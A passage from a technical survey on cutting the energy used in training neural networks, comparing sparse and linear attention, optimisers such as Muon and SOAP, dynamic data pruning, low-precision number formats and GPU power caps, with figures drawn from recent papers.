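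On small devices, memory can matter more than arithmetic, because all the experts have to be loaded even though each token uses only a few. In *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?*, Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran OLMoE on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with 8 GB of memory. OLMoE filled the memory and used 2.1 times as much energy per token as a dense model with one billion weights. Routing took under 9% of the time spent in the expert layers. They conclude that resource use on such devices depends on the total number of weights, not the number active.

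*Sustainability Is Not Linear*, a 2026 study of a portable device, found that OLMoE's energy use was close to that of dense models with one to two billion weights, in line with its 1.3 billion active weights. Alfarizy and colleagues found a clear energy penalty, but the two findings disagree less than they seem to. In Alfarizy and colleagues' tests, OLMoE was slower than the one-billion-weight model but faster than a dense model with two billion.

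### Cheaper attention

The formula also leaves out computation that grows with the length of the text. In an attention layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value for each token, all of them lists of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, then averages those tokens' values, giving more weight to closer matches. A text of $n$ tokens therefore needs about $n^2/2$ comparisons. That is 8 million for 4,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million, so 250 times as much text needs 62,500 times as many comparisons.

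DeepSeek-V4 avoids most of these comparisons in two ways, in alternating layers:

- Compressed sparse attention merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry. A cheap, low-precision scoring step ranks the entries, and in V4-Pro each token attends only to the best 1,024.
- Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all of them. For a million tokens, that is about 7,800 entries.

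Both also give each token the uncompressed keys and values of the latest 128 tokens, because nearby words usually matter most. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations to generate a token as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, although it has more active weights. This is a count of operations, not a measurement of energy, and the saving is smaller for shorter texts. Training also benefits if the texts are long. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with ordinary attention for the first trillion tokens and switched to sparse attention once the texts reached 64,000 tokens.

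The successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, has 16 billion active weights when it generates text and 8 billion when it processes a prompt, because most prompt tokens skip the upper half of the layers (DeepSeek, 2026). Its base version performs about as well as V4-Pro's with a third of the active weights. By the formula, its training took about $4.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, 55% fewer than V4-Pro's. But DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion, and credits part of the improvement to better data. The saving comes from both the better architecture and the larger, better dataset, whose effects are hard to separate, so it fails the equal-data test.

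Linear attention goes further and drops the comparisons with earlier tokens altogether. The layer keeps a memory of fixed size, a matrix $S$, and updates it once per token. In the version that Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, used, the update is

$$
S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\left(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t
$$

The factor $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, makes old content fade. The bracket weakens or reverses whatever is already stored under the key $k_t$, and the last term writes in the new value $v_t$. The layer reads from the memory by multiplying it by the query $q_t$, which gives the output $y_t$. Each token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. But a fixed-size memory can't hold everything, so models built only from such layers are poor at copying and recall.

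Merrill and colleagues therefore mixed the two. They replaced the attention in three of every four layers of Olmo 3 7B, Ai2's dense transformer. The hybrid had almost the same number of weights and trained about as fast per token. It reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer. This is among the cleanest comparisons available for a large model, though a few training settings also changed. At the end of pretraining, the hybrid was ahead in mathematics but behind on code (17.1 against 19.6) and general question answering. After a further stage of training, it led in all the main categories.

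These results don't include energy measurements, but similar speed on the same kind of chip suggests similar energy per token. If Olmo 3 7B used as much energy per token as Ai2's earlier 7B model, training it on 6 trillion tokens would have taken about 235 MWh, and a 35% cut would save around 80 MWh.

The hybrid saves energy here by processing fewer tokens, not by using less energy per token. If a run goes through its text only once, stopping 35% earlier means the model sees 35% less distinct text. This saves the same energy as training on a dataset 35% smaller, except that nobody has to decide which documents to delete. A team that uses all its text would get a better model from the hybrid but save no energy.

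### Vision, and searching for efficient designs

Image classifiers vary widely in energy use. Wilson and colleagues found that Swin-T uses 2.5 times as much energy per epoch as ResNet-34, a much bigger difference than they got from pruning a quarter of the images. But switching from Swin-T to ResNet-34 also lowers accuracy by several points.

Designers can also reduce the computation in individual layers. An ordinary convolution, the basic operation in networks like ResNet, slides small filters across the image and combines all the input channels at once. With 3 × 3 filters and 256 channels in and out, it takes 9 × 256 × 256, or about 590,000, multiplications at each position. A depthwise separable convolution filters each channel separately and then mixes the channels, which takes 9 × 256 + 256 × 256, or about 68,000. That is nearly nine times fewer multiplications, but electricity use may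 not fall by as much because the layer still has to move the same image data in and out of memory.

This is why some researchers measure energy use when they search for efficient designs. In architecture search, a program proposes many candidate networks, trains each at least briefly, and uses the results to propose better ones. An energy-aware search scores candidates on accuracy and on the electricity that sensors record while they run, instead of on their operation counts. It can then reject a network that performs few operations but leaves the GPU idle.

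Searching for a better architecture can use a lot of energy. Lakim and colleagues point out that the headline figures in Strubell and colleagues' influential 2019 warning about AI's emissions came from architecture search, which was already relatively rare for the largest models by 2022. A search that trained 100 candidates for 30 epochs each, at ResNet-50's 0.394 kWh per epoch, would use about 1,180 kWh, as much as ten full 300-epoch runs. If the winning network matched ResNet-50's accuracy with 30% less energy, each later training run would save about 35 kWh, and the search would break even after about 33 runs. Pruning with a selection run breaks even after three or four, but a leaner network also saves energy each time someone uses it.

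## How much can a better training algorithm save?

A better optimiser can bring a network to the same quality in fewer steps, but each step usually takes more arithmetic. It saves energy only if the reduction in steps outweighs the extra arithmetic per step.

### From gradients to weight updates

The simplest optimiser multiplies the gradient $G$ by a small number, the learning rate $\eta$, and subtracts the result from the weights $W$:

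$$
W \leftarrow W - \eta\, G
$$

Teams usually start with a high learning rate to make fast progress, then lower it towards zero by the end of the run so the weights can settle. A network therefore tends to reach its best performance only after the learning rate has fully decayed.

A single learning rate suits some weights badly, because one weight's gradient can be a thousand times larger than another's. AdamW corrects for this by keeping two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient ($m$) and one of its square ($v$):

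$$
m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)G, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)G^2, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}
$$

If a weight's gradient is always about 0.001, then $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ are both about 0.001 and the step is about $\eta$. A weight whose gradient is always about 1 gets the same step. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which discourages overfitting. The whole update takes only a few operations per weight.

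AdamW adjusts each weight separately, although the weights of a layer work together as a matrix. Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, updates the matrix as a whole. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. In the running average of the gradients, $M$, a few strong patterns tend to drown out the rest. Muon keeps the patterns but sets all their strengths to about 1:

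$$
M = U\Sigma V^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad O \approx UV^\top
$$

The usual explanation for Muon's faster learning is that it lets the network learn weaker patterns, which also carry useful information, as quickly as strong ones.

Finding the patterns exactly would be slow, so Muon uses a shortcut called Newton–Schulz iteration. It scales $M$ down to get a starting matrix $X$, then repeats one calculation, normally five times:

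$$
X \leftarrow 3.4445\,X - 4.7750\,(XX^\top)X + 2.0315\,(XX^\top)^2X
$$

This applies the same polynomial to every singular value, turning 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 into about 0.77, 0.71 and 0.70. The fifty-fold difference between the largest and smallest shrinks to about 10%.

The extra cost comes from multiplying whole matrices. For an $m \times n$ matrix, with $m$ the shorter side, each round takes about $2m^2n + m^3$ multiplications. Computing the gradient takes about three multiplications per weight for each token in the batch. For a square matrix and a batch of $B$ tokens, the ratio of Muon's extra work to the gradient's is therefore

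$$
\frac{5 \times 3m^3}{3m^2B} = \frac{5m}{B}
$$

Muon adds almost 50% more arithmetic to a training step when the matrices have 384 rows and each step uses 4,096 tokens. At a realistic size for a large language model, with 4,096 rows and 25 million tokens, it adds less than 0.1%. The overhead is larger in mixture-of-experts models because each expert receives only a small share of the tokens, but Muon must process every expert's matrices.

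Shampoo, an older relative of Muon, keeps running statistics on how the rows and columns of the gradient vary together and uses them to rescale it. SOAP uses the same statistics to rotate the gradient into coordinates where AdamW's rule works better, then applies that rule. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) shows that, without running averages, Shampoo's update is identical to Muon's. Shampoo and SOAP both store far more data than Muon, which keeps one running average per weight, compared with AdamW's two.

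### The break-even rule

Suppose a run needs $S$ steps and the machine completes $q$ steps per hour. The run takes $S/q$ hours, so a new optimiser saves time only if

$$
\frac{S_{\text{new}}}{S_{\text{old}}} < \frac{q_{\text{new}}}{q_{\text{old}}}
$$

A training algorithm with slower steps saves time only if the fraction of the old algorithm's steps it needs is smaller than its relative speed. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 33.6 million weights on one A100 GPU, where Muon ran steps at 0.47 times AdamW's speed. To save time there, Muon had to finish in under 47% of AdamW's steps.

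They also trained a smaller language model and two small image classifiers. They tried 23 settings for each optimiser on each task, then ran the best ones five times each. After processing the same data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. After the same training time, its loss was lower on the image classifiers but higher on the language models.

The table adds timings for a diffusion model (a generator that learns to remove noise) from *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025), a larger image classifier from *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026), and a language model with one billion weights from *Spectral Allocation* (2026). It also includes a language model with 760 million weights that Yu, Heo and colleagues trained with several optimisers in *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026).

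| Model | Muon's throughput (AdamW = 1) | Result when time counts |
|---|---|---|
| Two small language models (Akhtar and colleagues) | 0.38 and 0.47 | Muon's loss higher by 3.6% and 0.7% |
| Two small image classifiers (Akhtar and colleagues) | 0.34 and 0.41 | Muon's loss lower by 40% and 41% |
| Diffusion model (*Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems*) | 0.69 | Muon still ahead, by much less than per step |
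| Larger image classifier (*Muon in Vision Transformers*) | 0.77 and 0.90, on two datasets | Muon's accuracy gain outweighs the slowdown |
| 760-million-weight language model (Yu and colleagues) | 0.87 | Muon takes 5% longer to reach AdamW's final loss |
| One-billion-weight language model (*Spectral Allocation*) | about 0.91 | Timing of single steps only |

Akhtar and colleagues' image classifiers had the lowest throughput, even though Muon should add only about a tenth to their arithmetic by the formula above. Muon's update took 63–70% of their training time, probably because GPUs handle many small matrix multiplications inefficiently, though Akhtar and colleagues did not isolate the cause. In one of their language models, reducing Newton–Schulz from five rounds to three shortened training time by 22% and barely slowed learning.

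Because SOAP runs slowly, it has to cut the number of training steps by more to save time. Its speed was 0.43 times AdamW's in Yu and colleagues' experiment and 0.58 times in the diffusion benchmark. On the 760-million-weight model, SOAP took 22.7 hours to reach the loss that AdamW reached in 10.6. Yu and colleagues' own optimiser, FOAM, keeps only the part of SOAP's statistics that describes a layer's inputs. It matched AdamW's time and went on to reach a lower loss.

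### From time to energy

All of these comparisons measure time or steps. Energy also depends on power, so the rule for energy multiplies the right-hand side by the old optimiser's average power divided by the new one's. A GPU that waits between small matrix operations draws less power than one at full load, so Muon could take slightly longer than the old optimiser and still use no more energy. None of the results above test this directly.

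*An Analysis of Optimizer Choice on Energy Efficiency and Performance* (Almog, 2025) estimated energy with CodeCarbon, but only for eight older optimisers training tiny image classifiers on a laptop. On CIFAR-10, all eight emitted carbon at nearly the same rate per second, within about 5%, so the fastest run also had roughly the lowest total emissions. This supports using training time as a stand-in for energy when all the optimisers need little computation.

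The CIFAR-100 figures are less credible. AdamW's runs took about 30% less time on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, with almost the same network, yet their recorded emissions were 24 times lower. Only the runs with SGD, the simplest of the eight optimisers, had an emission rate similar to that on CIFAR-10. Almog concludes that SGD has an unusually high emission rate on harder datasets, but a measurement fault in the other runs is a more likely explanation.

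### Speed-ups that disappeared

The equal-time comparison of the language models has a weakness that probably made Muon look worse. Akhtar and colleagues planned every run for 5,000 steps and lowered the learning rate over that span. When AdamW finished, Muon had completed 38–47% of its steps, and its learning rate was still above 60% of its peak. If the Muon run had been planned for that shorter time, its learning rate would have finished falling, and it might have closed a gap as small as 0.7%. Yu and colleagues' time-to-loss figures have the same weakness.

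Earlier research often made this mistake in the opposite direction, which made the new method look better. Suppose an old method and a new one are both planned for 100,000 steps, and the new one finishes in 20 hours while the old one needs 30. If researchers compare the two networks at 20 hours, the old one does poorly only because its training is still making large updates to its weights. Had they planned the old run for 20 hours, the two networks might have performed equally well.

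Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, tested six published methods for speeding up training. They trained two language models, BERT and T5, for fixed budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours on a reference machine, lowering the learning rate to fit the budget for every method, including the ordinary baseline. At 24 hours, none of the six beat the baseline on downstream tasks by more than the variation between runs.

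The two new optimisers in the test, Lion and Sophia, did worse than AdamW. After 24 hours of training, BERT scored 77.9 on a set of language-understanding tasks with AdamW, 71.4 with Lion and 72.3 with Sophia. Layer stacking, which trains a shallow network first and then copies its layers to make a deeper one, helped T5 in short training runs. T5 with stacking scored 38.9 after six hours, compared with 34.2 for the baseline, but the baseline had overtaken it by 24 hours.

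Muon did not exist in 2023, and its advantage has since held up in far more tests than Lion's or Sophia's. But Kaddour and colleagues' experiment shows why a speed-up measured against a badly scheduled AdamW run is weak evidence of the energy a team would save.

### Muon on large models

In 2025 scaling experiments, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's training operations to reach comparable performance on large language models. At the throughput of 0.91 in the table, a run with 52% of the tokens would take 57% of the time, a saving of about 43%.

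Other estimates are much lower. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) found that Muon needed 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss in models with up to four billion weights. At the same throughput, that would save only 1–7% of the time. *Muon* (Mehta, Dandekar and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in models with up to 200 million weights, Muon needed 48–52% as many operations as AdamW but also 10–15% fewer tokens. These figures cannot both be right for one network, because the number of operations is proportional to the number of tokens. The paper's step counts for one model, 17,000 with Muon and 33,000 with AdamW, fit the larger saving.

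Part of the disagreement may come from the shape of the learning curve. Late in a run the loss falls very slowly, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in tokens, and the estimated saving depends on the target loss researchers choose. The saving also depends on batch size. Essential AI found that Muon's advantage held or grew as batches became larger, while AdamW needed more and more tokens.

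Measured time savings fall between the extremes. *AdaMuon* (2025) reports that a variant of Muon brought a language model with 1.5 billion weights to a given loss in 30.8% less time than Adam, a close relative of AdamW. The variant was only 2.9% quicker than ordinary Muon, which implies that Muon itself saved about 29%. PyTorch, the project behind a widely used training library, cites about 25% for another model of that size.

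Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA tested the largest models in this group, with up to 72 billion weights (8 billion active), trained on up to three trillion tokens. With batches of 25 million tokens, Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW on the same text. A version of SOAP did slightly better than Muon, after the team fixed an instability that had made an eight-billion-weight model fail to train. With batches of up to 100 million tokens, Muon and SOAP remained efficient while AdamW got worse.

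Muon's effect on the finished models was mixed. With the same batch size, a 30-billion-weight model averaged 82.5 on mathematics benchmarks when trained with Muon and 79.7 with AdamW, and the two versions were level on coding. A 72-billion-weight model, trained with batches twice as large for Muon as for AdamW, scored higher with Muon on coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0).

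As with mixture-of-experts models, these gains in quality save energy only if a team ends the run early. Larger batches let a team spread each step over more GPUs and finish sooner, but the GPUs still process the same number of tokens in total, so they use about the same amount of electricity unless they also spend less time waiting for each other.

At this scale the overhead of each Muon step is nearly zero, as expected from the $5m/B$ formula. NVIDIA timed Muon and AdamW on Kimi K2, a very large mixture-of-experts model, using 256 NVIDIA GPUs, and on a 30-billion-weight model using eight. Muon reduced throughput only very slightly in both tests. For developers of large models, training time can therefore fall by almost as much as the number of tokens, but that reduction could be anywhere from a tenth to a half.

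### AlgoPerf

Claims about optimisers are hard to compare because each team chooses its own model, baseline and settings. PyTorch cites a 35% speed-up for Muon from a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, but entrants may redesign the network as well as the optimiser. AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, isolates the training algorithm by fixing the hardware, datasets and models. Entrants may change only the optimiser, its schedule, the batch size and how the program picks examples for each step. The score depends on how quickly an entry reaches a set accuracy or error on each task.

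In the first competition, 10 teams submitted 18 entries across two tracks and eight tasks, including image classification, speech recognition and translation. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that Distributed Shampoo won the track that allowed five tuning attempts per task, cutting training time by about 28% on average compared with a well-tuned variant of AdamW. That average counts a run that missed its target as having reached it at the time limit. Distributed Shampoo was the fastest entry on only two of the eight tasks, and took more than twice as long as the fastest on translation.

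In the self-tuning track, where entries get no external tuning, Schedule-Free AdamW won and was about 8% faster than the baseline. It uses a running average of the weights as the finished model. Averaging smooths out the large steps, so the optimiser does not need to lower its learning rate towards the end of the run. A team therefore doesn't have to decide in advance how long to train, and can stop as soon as the model is good enough.

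Scoring the competition took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight V100 GPUs. At 300 W per GPU, that is at most 118 MWh, a thousand times the electricity of the ResNet-50 run worked through earlier.

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) repeated the self-tuning track with 13 entries, newer GPUs and a ninth task, training a language model. Each entry had to use one set of settings for all nine tasks. Schedule-Free AdamW came first again, reaching the target on six tasks. The second-place entry was submitted as a newer optimiser, AdEMAMix, whose special feature was meant to phase in gradually over 500,000 steps. No task lasted much more than 110,000 steps, so in practice the entry was a well-tuned AdamW.

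Muon ranked sixth, but it climbed when Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues made the targets easier, and it ranked first once the targets were 12% easier. An entry that narrowly misses a target scores nothing for that task, so Muon's low rank partly reflects near misses. However, making a target 12% easier is a much bigger concession on some tasks than on others, and a team that needs the full accuracy gains nothing from a fast run that stops short of it.

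Tuning also affects the result. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues ran 100 combinations of settings for several optimisers. With the best settings for each task, Muon averaged 1.97 times the speed needed to meet the time limit, and the AdamW variant 1.51 times. With one combination for all tasks, Muon fell to 0.93 and the AdamW variant to 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues likewise found that Muon lost more of its performance than AdamW did when each used a single randomly chosen setting. A small team that trains a model once could use more electricity on trial runs to tune Muon than Muon saves.

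The rankings don't carry over reliably to other workloads either. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that, on a mixture-of-experts model with 520 million weights, ordinary AdamW far outperformed the schedule-free version that won AlgoPerf. SOAP beat several rivals there but slowed down more than the other optimisers as models grew.

### Skipping examples without deleting them

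A training algorithm also determines which examples the network trains on at each step. Dynamic pruning keeps the full dataset on disk and skips a different selection in each epoch, so an example skipped in one epoch can return in a later one.

Skipping only easy examples would distort training, because the gradient would come mostly from the hard ones. *InfoBatch* (2023) describes a correction. The program skips a random share $r$ of the examples on which the network already does well and multiplies the gradients of the ones it keeps from that group by $1/(1-r)$. On average, the group then contributes what it would have contributed in full:

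$$
(1-r)\times\frac{1}{1-r}\,g = g
$$

Suppose 70% of ImageNet-1K's images are classed as easy in one epoch and the program skips half of those easy images. It then processes 832,000 images instead of 1.28 million, a cut of 35%, and gives each easy image it keeps double weight.

The correction holds only on average, so the gradient from a single batch can still point in the wrong direction. *OrderDP* (2026) reports that dynamic pruning makes accuracy and gradient size fluctuate more during training. Its example is an image classifier that skipped 70% of its training data, far more than the 35% above.

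Repeated random sampling, which Okanovic and colleagues studied, is simpler because the program draws a new random subset of the data in each epoch. In the tests in *Beyond Loss Values* (2026), an image classifier reached 78.2% accuracy with all the data, 77.3% with a new random subset each epoch, and 73.8% with the same random subset throughout. With half the images skipped in each epoch, new random subsets gave 75.3%. Fixed and new subsets require the same amount of processing, so keeping the full dataset on disk raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points without using more training energy.

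Drawing a new random subset each epoch also protects rare examples. A network that trains on a random 75% of ImageNet in each of 300 epochs will see every photograph about 225 times, including the rare ones. But it processes as many samples as it would in 225 ordinary epochs, so it should be compared with an ordinary run whose learning rate is scheduled for 225 epochs. Both approaches were among the best performers in Liu and Han's tests.

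Methods that choose examples more cleverly need extra computation to make the choice. Selective backpropagation runs every example through the network, then calculates gradients mainly for those with the largest errors. Running an example through the network takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on it, so skipping the gradient for half the examples saves only a third of the operations. RHO loss, a related method, is designed to pick examples that the network could learn but hasn't yet. It does this by comparing the network's errors with those of a second model trained on separate data.

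Kaddour and colleagues tested both methods on BERT. Neither beat ordinary training on validation loss with any of three text datasets. Ordinary training still matched them on later tasks when Kaddour and colleagues ignored the time spent choosing examples, so a faster way of choosing would not have put either method ahead.

Dynamic pruning loses its main advantage for the largest language models because it depends on the network seeing the same data many times. *InfoBatch* lists this as a limitation, since models such as GPT-3 go through most of their text about once. If the program skips a document in a single-pass run, the model never sees it, which has the same effect as deleting it from the dataset.

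## How much can software settings and power limits save on existing machines?

Software settings and power limits lower the energy used per sample by altering how the machine carries out the calculation. Unlike a better optimiser, they leave the calculation itself almost unchanged, and they don't change the data. Many take a few lines of code or a single command.

López-Rauhut and colleagues measured these settings on a machine a university lab might own. They trained ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier, on ImageNet-1K while a wattmeter recorded the whole server's electricity use every second. Most tests used one NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU from 2020. Other tests compared eight GPUs from five generations, released between 2015 and 2023. For each setting, they dropped the first ten minutes of the first epoch and averaged the readings over at least fifteen minutes of steady running.

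They measured images processed per joule, not the energy needed to reach a given accuracy. The last column of the table converts their gains into energy per image.

| Setting | Gain in images per joule | Cut in energy per image |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 (32-bit storage, shorter numbers for multiplying) | 63% | 39% |
| Automatic mixed precision | 188% | 65% |
| Compilation | about 8% | 7% |
| Mixed precision, compilation and fast attention together | over 300% | over 75% |

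### Mixed precision

Neural networks traditionally use 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. Mixed precision uses 16-bit numbers for most multiplications. One such format, BF16, covers the same range as 32-bit numbers but holds only two or three digits. Modern GPUs have special units that multiply these shorter numbers much faster, and only half as much data has to move between memory and processor.

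Training entirely in BF16 would fail because small updates would be lost to rounding. Near 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 gives 1 again. The program therefore keeps the weights in 32 bits, updates that copy, and rounds to BF16 only for the multiplications.

TF32 shortens numbers only as they enter the multiplying units and still stores them in 32 bits, so it doesn't reduce memory traffic. This probably explains part of its smaller gain.

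A mixed-precision run would have to process 2.88 times as many images to cancel the saving, which is unlikely, since BF16 is already the usual baseline for training large language models. But the saving depends on the chip. Mixed precision roughly halved the speed on the four oldest GPUs that López-Rauhut and colleagues tested, because those chips are poor at 16-bit arithmetic.

### Compilation and attention kernels

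A kernel is a small program that runs an operation on the GPU. PyTorch normally launches kernels one at a time. For example, one kernel multiplies two matrices and writes the result to memory, then the next reads it back to apply a simple function. A compiler analyzes the whole network first and merges such steps, so less data moves through memory. An option that only sped up launching gave no gain on the vision transformer, which suggests that the 8% came from the merged kernels.

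Attention benefits from a special kernel because its intermediate results are large. For a text of 8,192 tokens, a straightforward program stores a matrix of 67 million scores, or about 134 MB in 16-bit numbers, and each layer has many such matrices. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, computes the matrix in small tiles that fit in the chip's fastest memory. It uses each tile's scores immediately, then discards them, and the result is the same apart from rounding. If the gains in the table simply multiply, this kernel accounts for an improvement of roughly a quarter.

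The fourfold total applies only to a team that starts with none of these settings. Many teams already use mixed precision, so they have already made most of the saving. Others may have lost some of it without noticing when PyTorch 1.12 turned TF32 off by default to favour numerical accuracy. The earlier defaults were about 85% more efficient.

Updating the software also saves energy. With every available setting on, the same server processed nearly twice as many images per joule running PyTorch 2.2 as it did running version 1.7, from late 2020. But version 2.0 was 25% less efficient than the one before it, and efficiency has been largely flat since 2.2.

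### Training in eight and four bits

Developers of large language models have moved on to shorter number formats. An 8-bit multiplication nominally runs twice as fast as a BF16 one, but a whole training run speeds up by less. *LLMQ* (2025) reports that, for a model with seven billion weights, about 91% of the operations can use 8 bits and the rest stay in BF16. Even if the 8-bit operations took half the time, the whole training step would be only about 1.8 times as fast, and converting between formats reduces that gain.

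Measured gains are smaller still. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports that FP8 cut training time by 7–22% for models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, with accuracy comparable to BF16. In *μnit Scaling*, Narayan, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 13 billion weights as much as 33% faster with equal quality.

*Apertus* (2025) reports a less successful attempt with an open language model. The team switched an eight-billion-weight model to 8 bits after about eight trillion tokens, which raised throughput by 26%. Training looked stable for 300 billion tokens, but then the loss rose substantially and the team went back to the old format. In *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, Hernández-Cano, Garbaya and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked on Apertus, avoided the problem by redesigning the layers to produce fewer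 extreme values, and their 8-bit models matched BF16.

The 4-bit format that NVIDIA's newer chips use can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, gives every block of 16 values its own 8-bit scale, chosen so that the largest value in the block becomes 6. If the largest value is 0.03, the scale is 0.005. A value of 0.012 in the same block then becomes 2.4, rounds to 2, and comes back as 0.010, while a value of 0.001 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero.

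Rounding errors like these would build up over trillions of tokens if they always went the same way, so the program rounds gradients at random. It turns 2.4 into 3 in 40% of cases and into 2 in the rest, so the average is right. Developers also keep some sensitive layers in BF16.

In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) tested how much these precautions matter. An eight-billion-weight model with every layer in 4 bits broke down after 300 billion tokens. With the last 15% of the layers in BF16, the same model finished a trillion tokens with a training loss less than 1.2% above that of a BF16 run. For a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion weights, the gap was under 0.81%. Weaker recipes often looked better early on, and the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so a team can't rely on a short trial to choose a recipe.

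Training in 4 bits seems to have little effect on the finished models. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion weights on ten trillion tokens in 4 bits and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit version scored 62.58 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, and the 8-bit version scored 62.62. The 4-bit version was slightly ahead in mathematics (86.9 against 86.2) and behind in coding (56.7 against 59.5). *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that switching its larger model to 8 bits late in training improved the loss but not the test scores.

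*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports the smallest gap, below 0.4% on average, but its test was less strict. The developers continued training from three saved copies of the 4-bit model, taken at different points, in BF16 for 74 billion tokens each. This measures the short-term gain from switching to BF16, but not any damage that 4-bit training had already done to the weights.

The time saved by the 4-bit format is much less certain. NVIDIA's chips nominally do 4-bit arithmetic four to six times as fast as BF16 arithmetic. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) measured the speedup on a language model with eight billion weights. With NVIDIA's library, 4-bit training processed 47% more tokens per second than BF16, and the final training loss was 1.34% higher. Hu's hand-written kernels, which combine the number conversion with the multiplication, nearly doubled the speed,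 with a loss 2.11% higher. The gain can be smaller in production runs. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports a gain of about 20%, and its developer switched back to BF16 for the last quarter of the planned tokens.

One very large run showed no gain from lower-precision arithmetic. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes 30 days of training on 6,144 GPUs with a mixture of 4-bit, 8-bit and BF16 arithmetic. When engineers switched to BF16 alone for debugging, each GPU kept doing about as many operations per second. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) found that a weather model trained more slowly in 8 bits than in BF16 on one of NVIDIA's newest GPUs, which they blame on immature software.

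None of these training results include electricity readings. If a chip drew the same power in both formats, a 20% speed-up would save about 17% of the energy. Researchers have measured the energy directly only for models answering requests. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared 28 pairs of models and found that the 8-bit versions used 27% less GPU energy, with a median score change of −0.15 points. But *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found that with only 8 to 16 requests at a time, 8-bit models could use up to 56% more energy than BF16 ones, partly because the small batches left the GPU underused.

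### Power caps

A power cap limits how much power a GPU may draw. The GPU stays under the limit by lowering its clock frequency and voltage. It does the same calculations more slowly, so the cap doesn't change the number of epochs or the accuracy.

Slower chips can use less energy because power rises faster than speed. A GPU draws static power whenever it is on, and dynamic power when it works. Dynamic power grows roughly with the cube of the frequency, as Wu, Chung and Chowdhury (2026) explain in *Kareus*. If the chip runs at a fraction $f$ of its full speed, a job takes $1/f$ times as long, so its energy is

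$$
E \propto \frac{P_{\text{static}} + P_{\text{dynamic}}\, f^3}{f} = \frac{P_{\text{static}}}{f} + P_{\text{dynamic}}\, f^2
$$

Lowering $f$ shrinks the second term and enlarges the first. The total falls until the extra hours of static power outweigh the saving, so a cap below that point wastes energy.

*AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) gives figures for an H100 training ViT-L/16, a larger relative of the network above. The table applies them to one pass through ImageNet-1K, assuming the GPU draws its full power limit.

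| | 700 W limit | 400 W limit |
|---|---|---|
| Images per second | 306 | 259 |
| Time for one pass | 70 minutes | 82 minutes |
| GPU energy | 0.81 kWh | 0.55 kWh |
| Energy with another 200 W for the rest of the server | 1.05 kWh | 0.82 kWh |

The GPU uses about a third less energy, and the run takes 18% longer. The saving drops to 21% when the rest of the server is included. López-Rauhut and colleagues cite an improvement of up to 45% in images per joule from that benchmark, but this figure allows only 100 W for everything outside the GPUs in a four-GPU server. By comparison, Newkirk and colleagues' eight-GPU server drew 1.8 kW while idle. With the 200 W per GPU assumed here, the gain would be about 27%.

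López-Rauhut and colleagues gained only 4–5% on their own workstation cards, the A6000 and the newer RTX 5000 Ada, when they tested power limits in steps of 20 W. Older cards gained more. The workstation cards are rated at 250–300 W, so they may already run near their most efficient speed. The wattmeter readings also included the rest of the server.

The most efficient power limit depends on both the job and the GPU. In the same benchmark, the H100 was most efficient at 300 W for ResNet-50 and at 400 W for language-model pretraining. The H200, which has the same processor but faster memory, was most efficient at 500 W in pretraining. In *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) attributed this kind of difference to the memory, which can draw about 220 W on the H200 and 125 W on the H100. Under a tight cap, this leaves little power for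 the H200's processor. At 200 W, the processor's clock fell almost to its minimum, and the H200 ran a vision transformer much more slowly.

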